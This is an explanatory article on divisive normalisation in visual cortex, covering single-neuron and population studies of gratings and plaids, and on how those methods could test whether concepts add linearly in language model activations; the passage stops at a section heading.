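# Normalisation in sensory cortex as a template for testing whether concepts add linearly in AI models

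## What it means for responses to add

The simplest way a system can respond to two inputs, A and B, presented together is with the sum of its responses to A alone and B alone. A kitchen scale does this when it weighs two parcels at once. Many other systems do not. For example, when a small loudspeaker plays two sounds together, each close to the loudest it can produce, the output is much weaker than the two sounds combined.

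Neuroscientists have studied this question in the visual cortex since at least the early 1990s. The common finding, according to *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model*, is that a neuron's response to two images shown together is far smaller than the sum of its responses to each alone. Researchers have seen this in macaques, cats and tree shrews. The usual explanation is divisive normalisation, in which the input driving each neuron is divided by the pooled activity of many neurons. The same question applies to language models. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of these models, often treat a model's internal state as a sum of vectors, one for each concept in the text. They can measure whether the concepts really add, and neuroscience already has methods for doing so.

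### Additivity and homogeneity

Write f(A) for the response of a system to an input A. The system is additive if, for every pair of inputs,

f(A + B) = f(A) + f(B).

It is homogeneous if, for every input and every number c,

f(cA) = c f(A),

so that an input three times as strong gives a response three times as strong. A system with both properties is linear. Physicists and engineers call this the superposition principle, and "linear superposition" is a convenient name for the two properties together.

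Homogeneity does not guarantee additivity. A device that takes the lengths of a rectangle's two sides and returns the length of its diagonal is homogeneous, because doubling both sides doubles the diagonal. But it is not additive, because sides of 3 and 0 give 3 and sides of 0 and 4 give 4, while sides of 3 and 4 give 5 rather than 7. An additive system must, however, double its response when its input doubles, since doubling an input is the same as adding it to itself. A system whose response levels off as the input grows is therefore not additive.

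### Neurons, gratings and plaids

A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. Vision scientists often drive neurons in the primary visual cortex with a grating, a striped pattern of one orientation. Stripes suit these neurons because each neuron has elongated regions of the visual field that excite or inhibit it, as *Contrast Gain Control in Plaid Pattern Detection* explains. The experimenter can set the strength of the stimulus by changing the grating's contrast, roughly the difference between its light and dark stripes. Two gratings laid over each other form a plaid, which is a simple stand-in for a scene with several parts.

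Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023), in *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, overlaid pairs of gratings at right angles to form plaids, with each grating at a contrast of 0, 6, 12, 25 or 50 per cent. The 25 combinations included each grating on its own. They use "normalisation" both for the way a neuron's response levels off at high contrast and for the way its response to a plaid falls short of the sum of its responses to the two gratings alone. The two effects are related because doubling a grating's contrast is equivalent to adding an identical grating on top of it.

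Neurons also fire when the screen is blank, and this can make the response to a plaid look smaller than the sum of its parts when it isn't. Suppose a neuron fires 3 spikes per second to a grey screen, 11 to each grating and 19 to the plaid. The raw responses to the gratings sum to 22, which is more than 19. Subtracting the resting 3 spikes from each response leaves 8, 8 and 16, which add exactly. Zayyad and colleagues subtract the activity during grey screens before comparing responses.

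Recording from many neurons at once yields a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the population response. This list is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron, so it has a direction as well as a length. In *The geometry of masking in neural populations*, Ringach (2019) recorded a median of 111 neurons at a time in mouse visual cortex.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it. Some layers contain multi-layer perceptron (MLP) neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Before a layer takes in the residual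 stream, a normalisation layer typically divides the vector by its overall size, so transformers have a kind of division built in.

Transformer layers add their outputs, but this does not mean that concepts add. In *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, Işık (2026) gives the example of a feed-forward layer that receives the name Michael Jordan. One unit detects "Michael" and "Jordan" together, and the layer then adds a vector for "plays basketball" to the residual stream. Neither name alone would have produced that vector. The response to the two names is therefore not the sum of the responses to each, even though the final step is an exact addition.

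Two gratings can be added point by point on a screen, but there is no equally obvious way to add two sentences. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore describes a text as a list of feature values, such as whether it is a question, whether it is about dogs, and how positive it is. The paper then examines how the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, depend on that list. In the linear case, each feature has one fixed vector, and the activations are the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), calls the two parts of this idea "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling". They correspond to additivity and homogeneity, and they form the core of the linear representation hypothesis.

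### Two meanings of superposition

Interpretability researchers usually use "superposition" to mean the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions, rather than the idea that responses add. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as m features in d dimensions, with m much larger than d.

For example, five features can share the two dimensions of a flat sheet of paper as arrows of length one, starting from the same point and spaced 72 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, the direction of its arrow identifies it. Two active features can be mistaken for a different one, because the first and third arrows sum to a short arrow that points in the same direction as the second. This kind of storage therefore depends on few features being active at once.

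Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k features are active at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and read each one off, within a fixed error, by a weighted sum. For a given k, the number of features that fit therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that small artificial networks do store features this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats the idea as a hypothesis for large language models.

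Some researchers still use "superposition" in its older sense, which adds to the confusion. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) is mostly about having more features than neurons, but it also describes a purple with coordinates (1, 1) as a superposition of red and blue. Here the word just means addition, since there are two features and two dimensions to hold them.

A system can have either property, addition or crowding, without the other. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a small network that has addition without crowding. It receives more features than it has dimensions, gives each of the first few its own dimension and drops the rest. It stores features by matrix multiplication, so responses add exactly. The earlier example of five arrows becomes a case of crowding without addition if the network divides every vector by its length before passing it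 on. Each feature alone still gives an arrow of length 1. Two neighbouring arrows sum to an arrow of length 1.62, but the network passes on one of length 1, so responses no longer add even though five features still share two dimensions.

Both properties can also hold at once. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, build artificial activations as weighted sums of feature vectors with limited overlap. As *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out, a model that represents concepts linearly and has more concepts than dimensions must store them in superposition. This is probably why people so often conflate superposition with additivity, although evidence that a model stores features in superposition is not evidence that the features add.

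### Four rules of combination

A response that fails to add can still follow a rule. Take three units, which may be cortical neurons or entries in a transformer's activations, and let A and B now stand for the responses themselves:

A = (8, 0, 4) and B = (0, 8, 4).

One unit responds only to the first input, another only to the second, and a third to both. The exercise needs at least three units. With two units and two responses that point in different directions, some weighted sum of those responses would match any joint response.

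The strictest rule is exact addition, which gives a joint response of (8, 8, 8).

A looser rule multiplies the sum by one factor that all the units share. Averaging, for example, uses a factor of one half and gives (4, 4, 4). Halving every unit's response shortens the arrow but keeps its direction, so comparing directions alone would not distinguish the average from the sum.

A weighted sum is a looser rule still, because A and B each have their own factor, which may depend on the strengths of the inputs. If the first grating has much higher contrast, the weights might be 0.9 and 0.2, which makes the joint response (7.2, 1.6, 4.4). The unit that responds only to the weaker input then gives a fifth of the response it gives to that input alone, and the joint response points about 27 degrees away from the sum. Zayyad and colleagues describe the typical cortical response in roughly these terms,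 as an average weighted by contrast. If the weights are equal, the rule reduces to a shared factor, and if both are exactly 1, it reduces to addition.

All the weighted sums of A and B form a flat plane through the origin. Tring and Ringach (2018), in *On the Subspace Invariance of Population Responses*, call it subspace invariance when the joint response is one of these sums, whatever its weights.

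The last possibility is a joint response outside this plane, such as (2, 2, 10), which no pair of weights can produce. Only A drives the first unit, so a response of 2 there requires a weight of 0.25 on A. Likewise, the second unit requires a weight of 0.25 on B. With those weights, the third unit's response would be 2, but it is actually 10. Part of the joint response is therefore specific to the combination, like the basketball vector that neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" produced alone.

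### The normalisation index and the angle from the plane

Two measurements help to tell these cases apart. The normalisation index applies to one unit at a time. With R(A) and R(B) for the unit's single responses and R(AB) for its joint response, Zayyad and colleagues compute

index = [R(A) + R(B) − R(AB)] / [R(A) + R(B) + R(AB)].

The index is 0 when responses add exactly. Under averaging, the joint response is half the sum, so the index is 0.5 divided by 1.5, or 0.33, however unequal the single responses are. A unit that does not respond when both inputs are present scores 1, and a unit whose joint response exceeds the sum has a negative score. The median among the 341 mouse neurons that Zayyad and colleagues imaged was 0.15, which corresponds to a joint response of about 74 per cent of the sum. The index is unreliable for weak responses, because small errors change the ratio a lot, and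 they left out neurons that barely responded.

Some laboratories use the same name for a different quantity, the sum of the single responses divided by the joint response. On that scale, addition scores 1 and averaging scores 2, whereas a score of 1 on the scale of Zayyad and colleagues means complete suppression. *Effect of Cross-Orientation Normalization on Different Neural Measures in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* gives a median of 1.07 for spiking activity, which is very close to addition and converts to about 0.03 on the scale of Zayyad and colleagues.

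The angle from the plane applies to the whole population. It is the angle between the joint response and the plane containing the two single responses, and it is zero under subspace invariance. For the joint response (2, 2, 10), the nearest point in the plane is (4.67, 4.67, 4.67), which is 8.08 from the origin. Subtracting that point from the joint response leaves (−2.67, −2.67, 5.33), which is perpendicular to the plane and has a length of 6.53. The tangent of the angle is 6.53 divided by 8.08, so the angle is about 39 degrees.

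| Rule | Joint response | Index of each unit | Mean index | Angle from the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact addition | (8, 8, 8) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0° |
| Shared factor of one half | (4, 4, 4) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0° |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.2 | (7.2, 1.6, 4.4) | 0.05, 0.67, 0.29 | 0.34 | 0° |
| Outside the plane | (2, 2, 10) | 0.60, 0.60, −0.11 | 0.36 | 39° |

The mean index is nearly the same for averaging, the unequal weights and the response outside the plane, although the three populations behave quite differently. The spread of the index across units separates averaging, where it is zero, from the other two, where it is large. The angle distinguishes the response outside the plane, but it cannot separate exact addition from averaging because it is zero for both.

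## The view that cortex computes a normalised sum

Before the normalisation model was proposed, the leading account of simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) was a linear model. Simple cells make up about half of the neurons in V1, and each responds to light coming on in some regions of the visual field and to light going off in others. In this model, a simple cell multiplies the light at each point by a positive or negative weight and adds the results. Its firing rate follows that sum but cannot go below zero.

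*Linearity and Gain Control in V1 Simple Cells* (Carandini, Heeger and Movshon, 1999) explains why this model is attractive. An experimenter could record a cell's response to each pixel of a screen lit in turn, and could then predict its response to any image. The model also accounts for much of what simple cells do. Suppose a cell has a vertical strip of positive weights with negative weights on either side. A bright vertical stripe can cover the positive strip alone, but a horizontal stripe covers both positive and negative weights, which cancel, so the cell prefers vertical stripes. Similar reasoning explains why cells prefer stimuli of a certain size or direction of motion.

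### What the linear model missed

The response of a simple cell levels off as the contrast of a grating rises, and in some cells a further rise even reduces it. A linear cell would double its response whenever the contrast doubled, but in one cell that Carandini and colleagues describe, raising the contrast from 50 to 100 per cent increased the response very little.

Saturation depends on the contrast of the stimulus, not on how fast the neuron is firing. When the experimenters used stripes that were too fine or too coarse for the neuron, it fired far fewer spikes but still levelled off in the same way, so the ratio between its responses to two different gratings was the same at every contrast. If the neuron had levelled off because it could not fire any faster, that ratio would have shrunk, because its response to the preferred grating would have reached the limit first.

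The other failure is cross-orientation suppression. A neuron responds less to a grating that drives it well (the test) when a second grating at right angles (the mask) is laid over it, even though the mask alone produces no response. If responses simply added, the mask would make no difference. *Effect of Cross-Orientation Normalization on Different Neural Measures in Macaque Primary* includes a clear example from macaque recordings, in which a grating that produced almost no response at any contrast suppressed the response to the preferred grating.

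This suppression barely depends on the mask's direction of motion and depends only weakly on its orientation. It is also steady over time. A single simple cell responds to a drifting mask in pulses as each stripe passes, so suppression from one such cell would also pulse. Many cells with different preferences, firing at different moments, would produce a steady signal, which is one reason to look for the source in a large pool of neurons.

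### The normalisation equation

Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, proposed that neurons in V1 inhibit one another, and that this inhibition adjusts their responses for the contrast of the stimulus. The usual form of the equation for the response R of one neuron is

R = γ Dⁿ / (σⁿ + Σ Dₖⁿ).

D is the neuron's drive, the weighted sum of light from the linear model with negative values set to zero. The exponent n is usually between 1 and 3.5 for V1 neurons, and values above 1 exaggerate the difference between strong and weak drives. The sum Σ runs over the drives of all the neurons in the pool, which together respond to every orientation. The constant σ keeps the denominator above zero when the screen is blank and sets the contrast at which division starts to matter. The factor γ scales the whole response.

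The equation keeps the linear model and adds a division to it. Heeger (1993) used a version with n = 2. It attributed a cell's preference for one direction of motion to the linear stage and the cell's nonlinear behaviour to the squaring and the division. This explains why the linear model described the preferences of simple cells so well but got the size of their responses wrong.

For a single grating of contrast c, the neuron's own drive and the drives in the pool all grow in proportion to c. The response is then

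R = g cⁿ / (σⁿ + cⁿ),

where g depends on how well the grating suits the neuron. At contrasts far below σ, the denominator barely changes and the response grows as cⁿ. At contrasts far above σ, the numerator and denominator grow together and the response levels off at g. Two gratings of the same contrast differ only in g, so the ratio of the responses to them stays constant, as the recordings require.

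A mask that does not drive the neuron adds nothing to the numerator. It does drive other neurons in the pool, so it adds to the denominator:

R = g cⁿ / (σⁿ + cⁿ + mⁿ),

where m is the contrast of the mask. With n = 2, σ = 20 per cent and g = 1, a mask of 50 per cent contrast has the following effect.

| Contrast of the test | Response to the test alone | Response with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.03 |
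| 50% | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The first column of responses shows saturation, since doubling the contrast from 50 to 100 per cent adds only about 12 per cent to the response. The mask removes five sixths of the response to the weakest test but only a fifth of the response to the strongest. It has the same effect as raising σ from 20 to 54 per cent, so the neuron needs a higher test contrast to reach any given response. Carandini and colleagues describe this pattern in a real cell, which fired when a strong mask was present only if the test also had high contrast.

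Normalisation also predicts, less obviously, that a mask which drives the neuron weakly can either raise or lower the response, because it adds to both the numerator and the denominator. For simplicity, let n = 1 and σ = 10, and suppose that the mask drives the neuron a fifth as strongly as a test of the same contrast. Adding a 50 per cent mask then lowers the response to a 50 per cent test from 0.83 to 0.55, but raises the response to a 1 per cent test from 0.09 to 0.18. Carandini and colleagues found a cell in which the same mask raised the response at some contrasts and lowered it at others, which a fixed amount of inhibition from the mask could not do.

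### Tests on single neurons

Carandini, Heeger and Movshon had tested the model in 1997 on simple cells in anaesthetised macaques. They used gratings and plaids with many combinations of contrast, and fitted a single equation to all of a cell's responses at once. In their version, the size of the response to a plaid is proportional to

[size of (c₁L₁ + c₂L₂) / √(σ² + c₁² + c₂²)]ⁿ,

where L₁ and L₂ are the outputs of the linear stage for each grating at full contrast. These outputs rise and fall as the stripes drift past, which is why the equation refers to the size of their sum. Here the exponent comes after the division, because it represents the step from a cell's voltage to its firing rate. The equation fitted both saturation and suppression well.

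Normalisation also explained why responses in V1 arrive earlier as contrast increases, which would not happen in a linear cell. Carandini and colleagues suggested that the pool opens channels in the neuron's membrane and makes it leakier. A leakier membrane produces less voltage for a given input current, which amounts to division, and it also reacts faster.

The evidence for this mechanism is much weaker than for the equation. The researchers' fits implied that the membrane becomes about four times as leaky at full contrast, which they considered unlikely to be realistic. Direct measurements had given increases in leakiness from under 20 per cent to 300 per cent. Later researchers have proposed other mechanisms, including changes in background noise and nonlinear behaviour in the neurons that send input to V1. The equation could be right whichever of these mechanisms produces the division.

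Normalisation is also plausibly useful to a brain, because neurons can only fire over a limited range of rates while the contrast of a scene varies widely. If every neuron in a group divides by the same number, the responses fit into that range and keep their ratios, so later areas can decode the orientation of an edge whatever its contrast. Similar equations describe how receptors in a turtle's eye adapt to background light and how a second odour suppresses neurons in the smell system of fruit flies.

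### Population responses in cat cortex

The early tests used stimuli chosen to suit the neuron under study. But most V1 neurons prefer neither grating in any particular plaid, and nobody knew whether one set of constants would describe all the neurons together. Busse, Wade and Carandini (2009) tested this in nine experiments on anaesthetised cats, reported in *Representation of Concurrent Stimuli by Population Activity in Visual Cortex*.

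The researchers implanted a 10 by 10 grid of electrodes over 16 square millimetres of V1 and recorded spikes from small clusters of neurons at each electrode. A typical experiment gave 42 usable sites. They grouped the sites by preferred orientation into 12 bins, each 15 degrees wide, and averaged within each bin, so a population response in this study is a list of 12 numbers. The two gratings in a plaid were at right angles in five experiments, 45 degrees apart in two and 30 degrees apart in two. The researchers varied the contrast of each grating independently and subtracted the activity recorded during a grey screen from the responses.

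A single grating produced a bell-shaped profile across the bins that peaked at the neurons preferring the grating's orientation. Raising the contrast made the profile taller but did not change its shape, which means it lengthened the population response vector without changing its direction. A model in which contrast only multiplies a fixed profile explained 98.5 per cent of the variance on average.

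This does not follow from the behaviour of single neurons. If the most sharply tuned neurons needed high contrast to respond, for example, the profile would become narrower as contrast increased. Busse and colleagues checked 75 individually recorded neurons and found no relation between how sharply a neuron was tuned and how much contrast it needed.

When a plaid combined two gratings of 12 per cent contrast, the profile had two peaks, one at each grating's orientation. When the contrasts were 50 and 12 per cent, the profile had a single peak at the orientation of the stronger grating. The weaker grating contributed almost nothing, even though it produced a large response when shown alone.

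The researchers fitted each plaid response as a weighted sum of the two grating responses. In one experiment, the best weights were 0.77 each when both gratings had 12 per cent contrast, and 0.92 and 0.02 when the contrasts were 50 and 12 per cent. Across all the experiments, both weights were sizeable when the contrasts were similar, and the weaker grating's weight fell gradually as the contrasts moved apart. When the contrasts differed most, the population behaved as if only the stronger grating were on the screen, which Busse and colleagues call winner-take-all competition. Yu, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Inhibition and Cross-Pattern Detectors in Macaque V1*, did not find this in monkeys, where a grating of 8 per cent contrast still reduced responses to one of 32 per cent.

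Busse and colleagues then compared four rules for setting the weights. They measured fit as 1 minus the ratio of the typical error to the mean response, so a perfect fit scores 100 per cent.

| Rule for the weights | Fit at similar contrasts | Fit at dissimilar contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 93.8% | 81.7% |
| Stronger grating only | 72.8% | 91.9% |
| Normalisation | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| Best weights for each pair of contrasts | 94.4% over all contrasts | 94.4% over all contrasts |

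Equal weights and winner-take-all each work in one range of contrasts and fail in the other. Normalisation works in both, with one set of constants for each experiment. It has five free parameters: the overall responsiveness, two constants for the effect of contrast, and two for the shape of the bell curve. Choosing the best weights for each pair of contrasts requires another 16 parameters, or 21 in total.

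Normalisation is a special case of a weighted sum, so the freely chosen weights had to fit at least as well, but normalisation used 16 fewer parameters and fitted only about three percentage points worse. It also predicts the weights for untested pairs of contrasts, which a list of fitted weights cannot do.

### The weights that normalisation implies

For a population, Busse and colleagues write the normalisation model as

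R₁₂ = r (c₁ⁿG₁ + c₂ⁿG₂) / (c₅₀ⁿ + Cⁿ), with C = √(c₁² + c₂²).

G₁ and G₂ are the bell-shaped profiles for the two orientations, r is the overall responsiveness, and C is the combined contrast of the plaid. The constant c₅₀ corresponds to σ and is the contrast at which a single grating produces half its maximum response.

When only the first grating is on the screen, c₂ is zero and the equation becomes

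R₁ = r c₁ⁿG₁ / (c₅₀ⁿ + c₁ⁿ).

Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives r c₁ⁿG₁ = (c₅₀ⁿ + c₁ⁿ) R₁. The same holds for the second grating. Substituting both into the equation for the plaid gives

R₁₂ = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, with wᵢ = (c₅₀ⁿ + cᵢⁿ) / (c₅₀ⁿ + Cⁿ).

Each weight reflects how much more a grating's response is divided in the plaid than when the grating is shown alone. The combined contrast is larger than either contrast alone, so both weights are below 1. When both contrasts are far below c₅₀, the weights approach 1 and the population's response to the plaid is close to the sum of its responses to the two gratings.

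The median constants across the cat experiments were n = 1.5 and c₅₀ = 13.1 per cent. These give the following weights.

| Contrasts of the two gratings | Weight on the first | Weight on the second |
|---|---|---|
| 6% and 6% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 12% and 12% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 50% and 25% | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| 50% and 12% | 0.96 | 0.21 |

The last row shows that the competition comes from the shared denominator. Shown alone, a grating of 50 per cent contrast produces a response only about 1.9 times as large as one of 12 per cent, because the stronger grating's drive is divided by a larger number. In the plaid, both drives are divided by the same number, so their contributions differ by the full ratio of the numerators, which is (50/12)^1.5, or about 8.5.

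Under this model, every plaid response lies in the plane spanned by the two grating responses, whatever the contrasts, because the weights depend only on the contrasts and are the same for every unit.

However, Busse and colleagues found that c₅₀ varied widely among single neurons. With n = 1.5, and gratings of 50 and 12 per cent, a neuron with a c₅₀ of 10 per cent would give the weaker grating a weight of 0.18, while one with a c₅₀ of 40 per cent would give it 0.47. A population of such neurons would not stay exactly in the plane. Averaging the sites within each bin could hide this departure. Recordings of individual neurons in mice also contradict the weighted sum.

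The model also seems less accurate for gratings of equal contrast. The table predicts that their weights will fall from 0.86 to 0.62 as both contrasts rise from 6 to 50 per cent, but Busse and colleagues found no significant effect of overall contrast on these weights. Nine experiments may have been too few to detect one, although the predicted drop is large. The good overall fits show that normalisation captures the main effect, which is that of relative contrast, but the exact formula is less certain.

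### Recordings from people

Anaesthesia changes how the cortex behaves, so Busse and colleagues also recorded from five people who were awake and watching for a particular letter in a stream of letters. They placed a net of 128 electrodes on each person's scalp and used brain scans to estimate which part of the signal came from V1.

Electrodes on the scalp cannot separate neurons by preferred orientation. Instead, the researchers made the two gratings flicker at different rates, 4.5 times a second for the test and 3.6 for the mask. Each grating then produced its own rhythm in the signal, and they could follow both at once. For signals like these, the model gives the response to grating i as

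Rᵢ = r cᵢⁿ / (c₅₀ⁿ + Cⁿ).

The other grating now affects only the denominator, so it can only suppress the response. A mask of 25 per cent contrast reduced the response to the test, and raising the contrast of the test reduced the response to the mask.

The model explained 96.2 per cent of the variance, with n = 1.4 and c₅₀ = 12 per cent. A matching experiment measured slow electrical signals inside the visual cortex of four anaesthetised cats and gave n = 1.5 and c₅₀ = 13 per cent. This close agreement makes it unlikely that normalisation is caused by anaesthesia or specific to cats. But these signals pool neurons with all preferences, so they can't be used to test whether the population response stays in the plane. *Cross-orientation suppression in human visual cortex* (Brouwer and Heeger, 2011) recovered some of the differences between these neurons by using brain imaging to estimate activity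 in several separate channels while people viewed vertical gratings with and without a horizontal mask.

### Averaging in tree shrews and monkeys

Earlier in 2009, MacEvoy, Tucker and Fitzpatrick reported a simpler rule for V1 in tree shrews. When two gratings had the same contrast, the population response to the plaid resembled the average of the two grating responses, which corresponds to weights of 0.5, whatever that contrast was. In cats, Busse and colleagues found a mean weight of 0.67 for equal contrasts, with a standard deviation of 0.14 across experiments. The cat figure converts to about 0.20 on the normalisation index of Zayyad and colleagues, between their median for mice and the value for averaging.

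Normalisation can produce either result. For two gratings of equal contrast c, the combined contrast C is √2 times c. If c is far above c₅₀, then c₅₀ hardly matters and each weight approaches

cⁿ / (√2 c)ⁿ = 1 / 2^(n/2).

With n = 2 this is exactly one half, which is averaging. With n = 1.5 it is 0.59, so a modest difference in the exponent could explain much of the gap between the species. Busse and colleagues suggest that the gap may instead come from the method, since the tree shrew study measured signals related to blood flow and theirs measured spikes. Under either explanation, averaging is a special case of the normalisation model.

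Averaging also appears much later in the visual system, in the inferotemporal cortex, which contains neurons that respond to whole objects such as faces. Four years before the cat recordings, Zoccolan, Cox and DiCarlo recorded from 104 of these neurons in three monkeys (*Multiple Object Response Normalization in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*). The monkeys looked at a fixed point while images of one, two or three objects flashed for a tenth of a second each. The objects never touched or overlapped.

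Of these neurons, 79 responded to at least one object shown alone. The researchers plotted each response to a pair against the sum of the responses to its two objects. Exact addition would give a slope of 1, and averaging would give 0.5. The measured slope was 0.55. For sets of three objects, averaging predicts a slope of 0.33, and the measured slope was 0.37. The result for three objects rules out the idea that a second object halves the response and further objects make no difference.

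Normalisation produces this averaging if every object drives the pool about equally. Suppose that n = 1 and each object adds P to the denominator, where P is much larger than σ. A neuron with drives D₁ and D₂ then responds with D₁/P to the first object, D₂/P to the second and (D₁ + D₂)/2P to both, which is the average of the two separate responses. A third object makes the denominator 3P. An object that leaves the neuron silent still adds P, so it should reduce the response to a preferred object. Zoccolan and colleagues found that such objects greatly reduced that response. This is the same effect as cross-orientation suppression, with objects in place of gratings.

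When two objects appeared together, object neurons averaged their responses to each object alone. Many researchers had expected these neurons to ignore clutter and give the larger of the two responses. An average over many trials could also arise if the monkeys paid attention to one object on some trials and to the other on the rest. The spike counts for a pair would then be a mixture of the counts for each object alone. Zoccolan and colleagues compared the observed counts with such a mixture and concluded that shifts of attention could not explain the averaging.

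The averaging rule is less exact for individual neurons than for the population. In the 34 most selective neurons, averaging explained a median of 63 per cent of the variance that remained after allowing for random variation between trials. Letting each neuron scale the sum differently, by fitting its own best straight line, raised this only to 67 per cent, so about a third of that variance depends on something other than the sum of the two responses. The study did not vary the objects' contrast, so it could not show whether a higher-contrast object takes weight from a lower-contrast one. Similar averaging also occurs in some artificial vision networks.

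### What later areas receive

Normalisation in V1 affects the information about a scene that is available to the rest of the brain. Area MT, which analyses motion, contains pattern cells that respond to the overall direction of a moving plaid rather than the directions of its two gratings. Busse and colleagues simulated such a cell with inputs from a normalised V1. When the gratings had contrasts of 75 and 25 per cent, the weaker one nearly disappeared from the V1 response, and the simulated cell responded to the direction of the stronger one. People tend to make a similar mistake, seeing a plaid with unequal contrasts as moving in the direction of its stronger grating.

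In *How MT cells analyze the motion of visual patterns*, Rust, Mante and colleagues measured responses to plaids made from many pairs of directions. They found that no additive combination of grating responses could approximate those of a pattern cell, but that a model that sums normalised responses described the cells successfully. In the model, twelve groups of V1 neurons, each preferring a different direction, respond to the stimulus. The MT cell takes a weighted sum of their normalised responses, with positive and negative weights, and a nonlinear function converts that sum into a firing rate.

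The researchers fitted this model using random mixtures of six gratings that changed every 160 milliseconds. They then used it, without further adjustment, to predict separate measurements with single gratings and ordinary plaids. It reproduced the behaviour of pattern cells as well as that of cells that respond to the individual gratings. The main differences were that pattern cells drew on V1 neurons with a wider range of preferred directions, received stronger inhibition, and had inputs whose normalisation depended more on direction.

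The last step of this model can produce a response that a normalised sum alone could not. Suppose that each grating alone brings the weighted sum in an MT cell to 10, and that the cell fires only above 11. If normalisation gives each grating a weight of 0.62, the plaid brings the sum to 12.4 and the cell fires, although neither grating alone makes it fire. Other MT cells may respond to both gratings, but this cell's firing can still take the population's response to the plaid out of the plane spanned by its responses to the two gratings alone, even when the V1 responses that feed it stay within the corresponding plane for V1.

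## Where the normalised sum fails in cortex

At least in mice, V1 also contains neurons that fire to a plaid but hardly at all to either of its gratings. Tring and Ringach found a median angle of about 55 degrees in mice between the plaid response and the plane of the two grating responses. The normalised sum predicts an angle of zero. At 55 degrees, the part of the plaid response outside the plane is 1.4 times as long as the part inside it, so even the best weighted sum of the grating responses leaves most of the plaid response unexplained.

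Tring and Ringach traced this to a strong negative correlation across neurons, in which those that responded most to the gratings tended to respond least to the plaid. A sum with positive weights gives the opposite pattern, because a neuron that responds strongly to both gratings must then respond strongly to the plaid. They concluded that their result rules out many models of population coding, including averaging models and gain-control models such as normalisation.

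### Oblique stripes in the plaid

Their suggested explanation is that an early stage of the visual system distorts the plaid. Write the brightness of a vertical grating, relative to grey, as cos x, and that of a horizontal grating as cos y. Suppose that an early stage adds some of the square of this signal to its output. For the plaid, the square is

(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y).

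The terms in 2x and 2y are finer stripes at the original orientations, and each grating shown alone also produces its own term. The last two terms, which only the plaid produces, are gratings tilted 45 degrees to either side, with stripes about 1.4 times as fine as the originals. A neuron that prefers oblique stripes could therefore respond to the plaid but to neither grating alone. Squaring is the simplest distortion with this effect.

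If this explanation is right, Tring and Ringach's conclusion about gain control is too broad. The cortex might still normalise its input, but a plaid would reach it as several gratings instead of two. The angle from the plane depends on every stage between the screen and the recorded neurons, so it cannot show on its own at which stage the rule failed.

### A rotating grating with and without a mask

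The follow-up study by Ringach covered 3,920 neurons in five mice. A grating rotated through every orientation once every 10 seconds, either alone or on top of a fixed vertical grating that served as a mask. The study could therefore measure responses to every orientation with and without the mask.

The mask silenced some neurons. Others kept the same preferred orientation but responded less, as normalisation predicts, and some barely changed. Still others responded more with the mask, including some that had hardly responded to any single grating. Across all neurons, the correlation between mean responses with and without the mask was −0.55.

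Ringach called the tenth of neurons that gained most from the mask "plaid cells" and the tenth that lost most "grating cells". The two groups are the ends of a continuous range, and he found no evidence that they are separate types. In grating cells, the mask reduced responses by about a third without changing their tuning. Plaid cells responded best when the rotating grating was horizontal, at right angles to the mask. Without the mask, they responded weakly and preferred vertical stripes. This counts against the idea that oblique stripes drive them, since such neurons should prefer oblique gratings. Ringach suggests instead that the added grating frees plaid cells from inhibition by neurons that prefer oblique orientations.

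The angle from the plane was more than 30 degrees. Noise alone can produce some angle, because random errors across a hundred neurons will rarely fall within a plane. But Ringach averaged about 90 cycles of each condition, which reduces the noise, and the plaid cells support the same conclusion without relying on the angle. If a neuron is silent for both gratings, every weighted sum of its responses is zero, so no such sum can explain a response to the plaid.

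He did find a rule that fits. It is an affine transformation, which turns each unmasked response r into a masked one by

T(r) = Ar + t,

where the matrix A can rotate and stretch the responses and the vector t shifts them all by the same amount. The normalised sum is a special case. When both contrasts are fixed, it multiplies the response to the rotating grating by one weight and adds a fixed multiple of the response to the mask. In Ringach's version, A can do more than rescale, and t can point in any direction.

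Five dimensions were enough to describe the population responses well. He fitted the transformation to the responses' directions and ignored their lengths, because changes in the animal's state, such as running, mostly altered the length. In every experiment, distances between the fitted responses correlated above 0.92 with distances between the measured ones.

The fit is good, but an affine transformation in five dimensions has 30 adjustable numbers, whereas the weighted sum has two. Ringach also fitted each experiment separately, always with the same mask. His result shows that masking changes the population in an orderly way despite the variety among neurons. It does not predict the effect of a different mask or contrast, and making such predictions is the main strength of the normalisation equation.

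The change also affected how well the population represented orientation. With the mask present, orientations close to vertical became harder to tell apart, while those close to horizontal were unaffected. A decoder that estimated orientation by comparing masked responses with unmasked ones erred towards the mask's orientation.

### Neurons with different constants and pools

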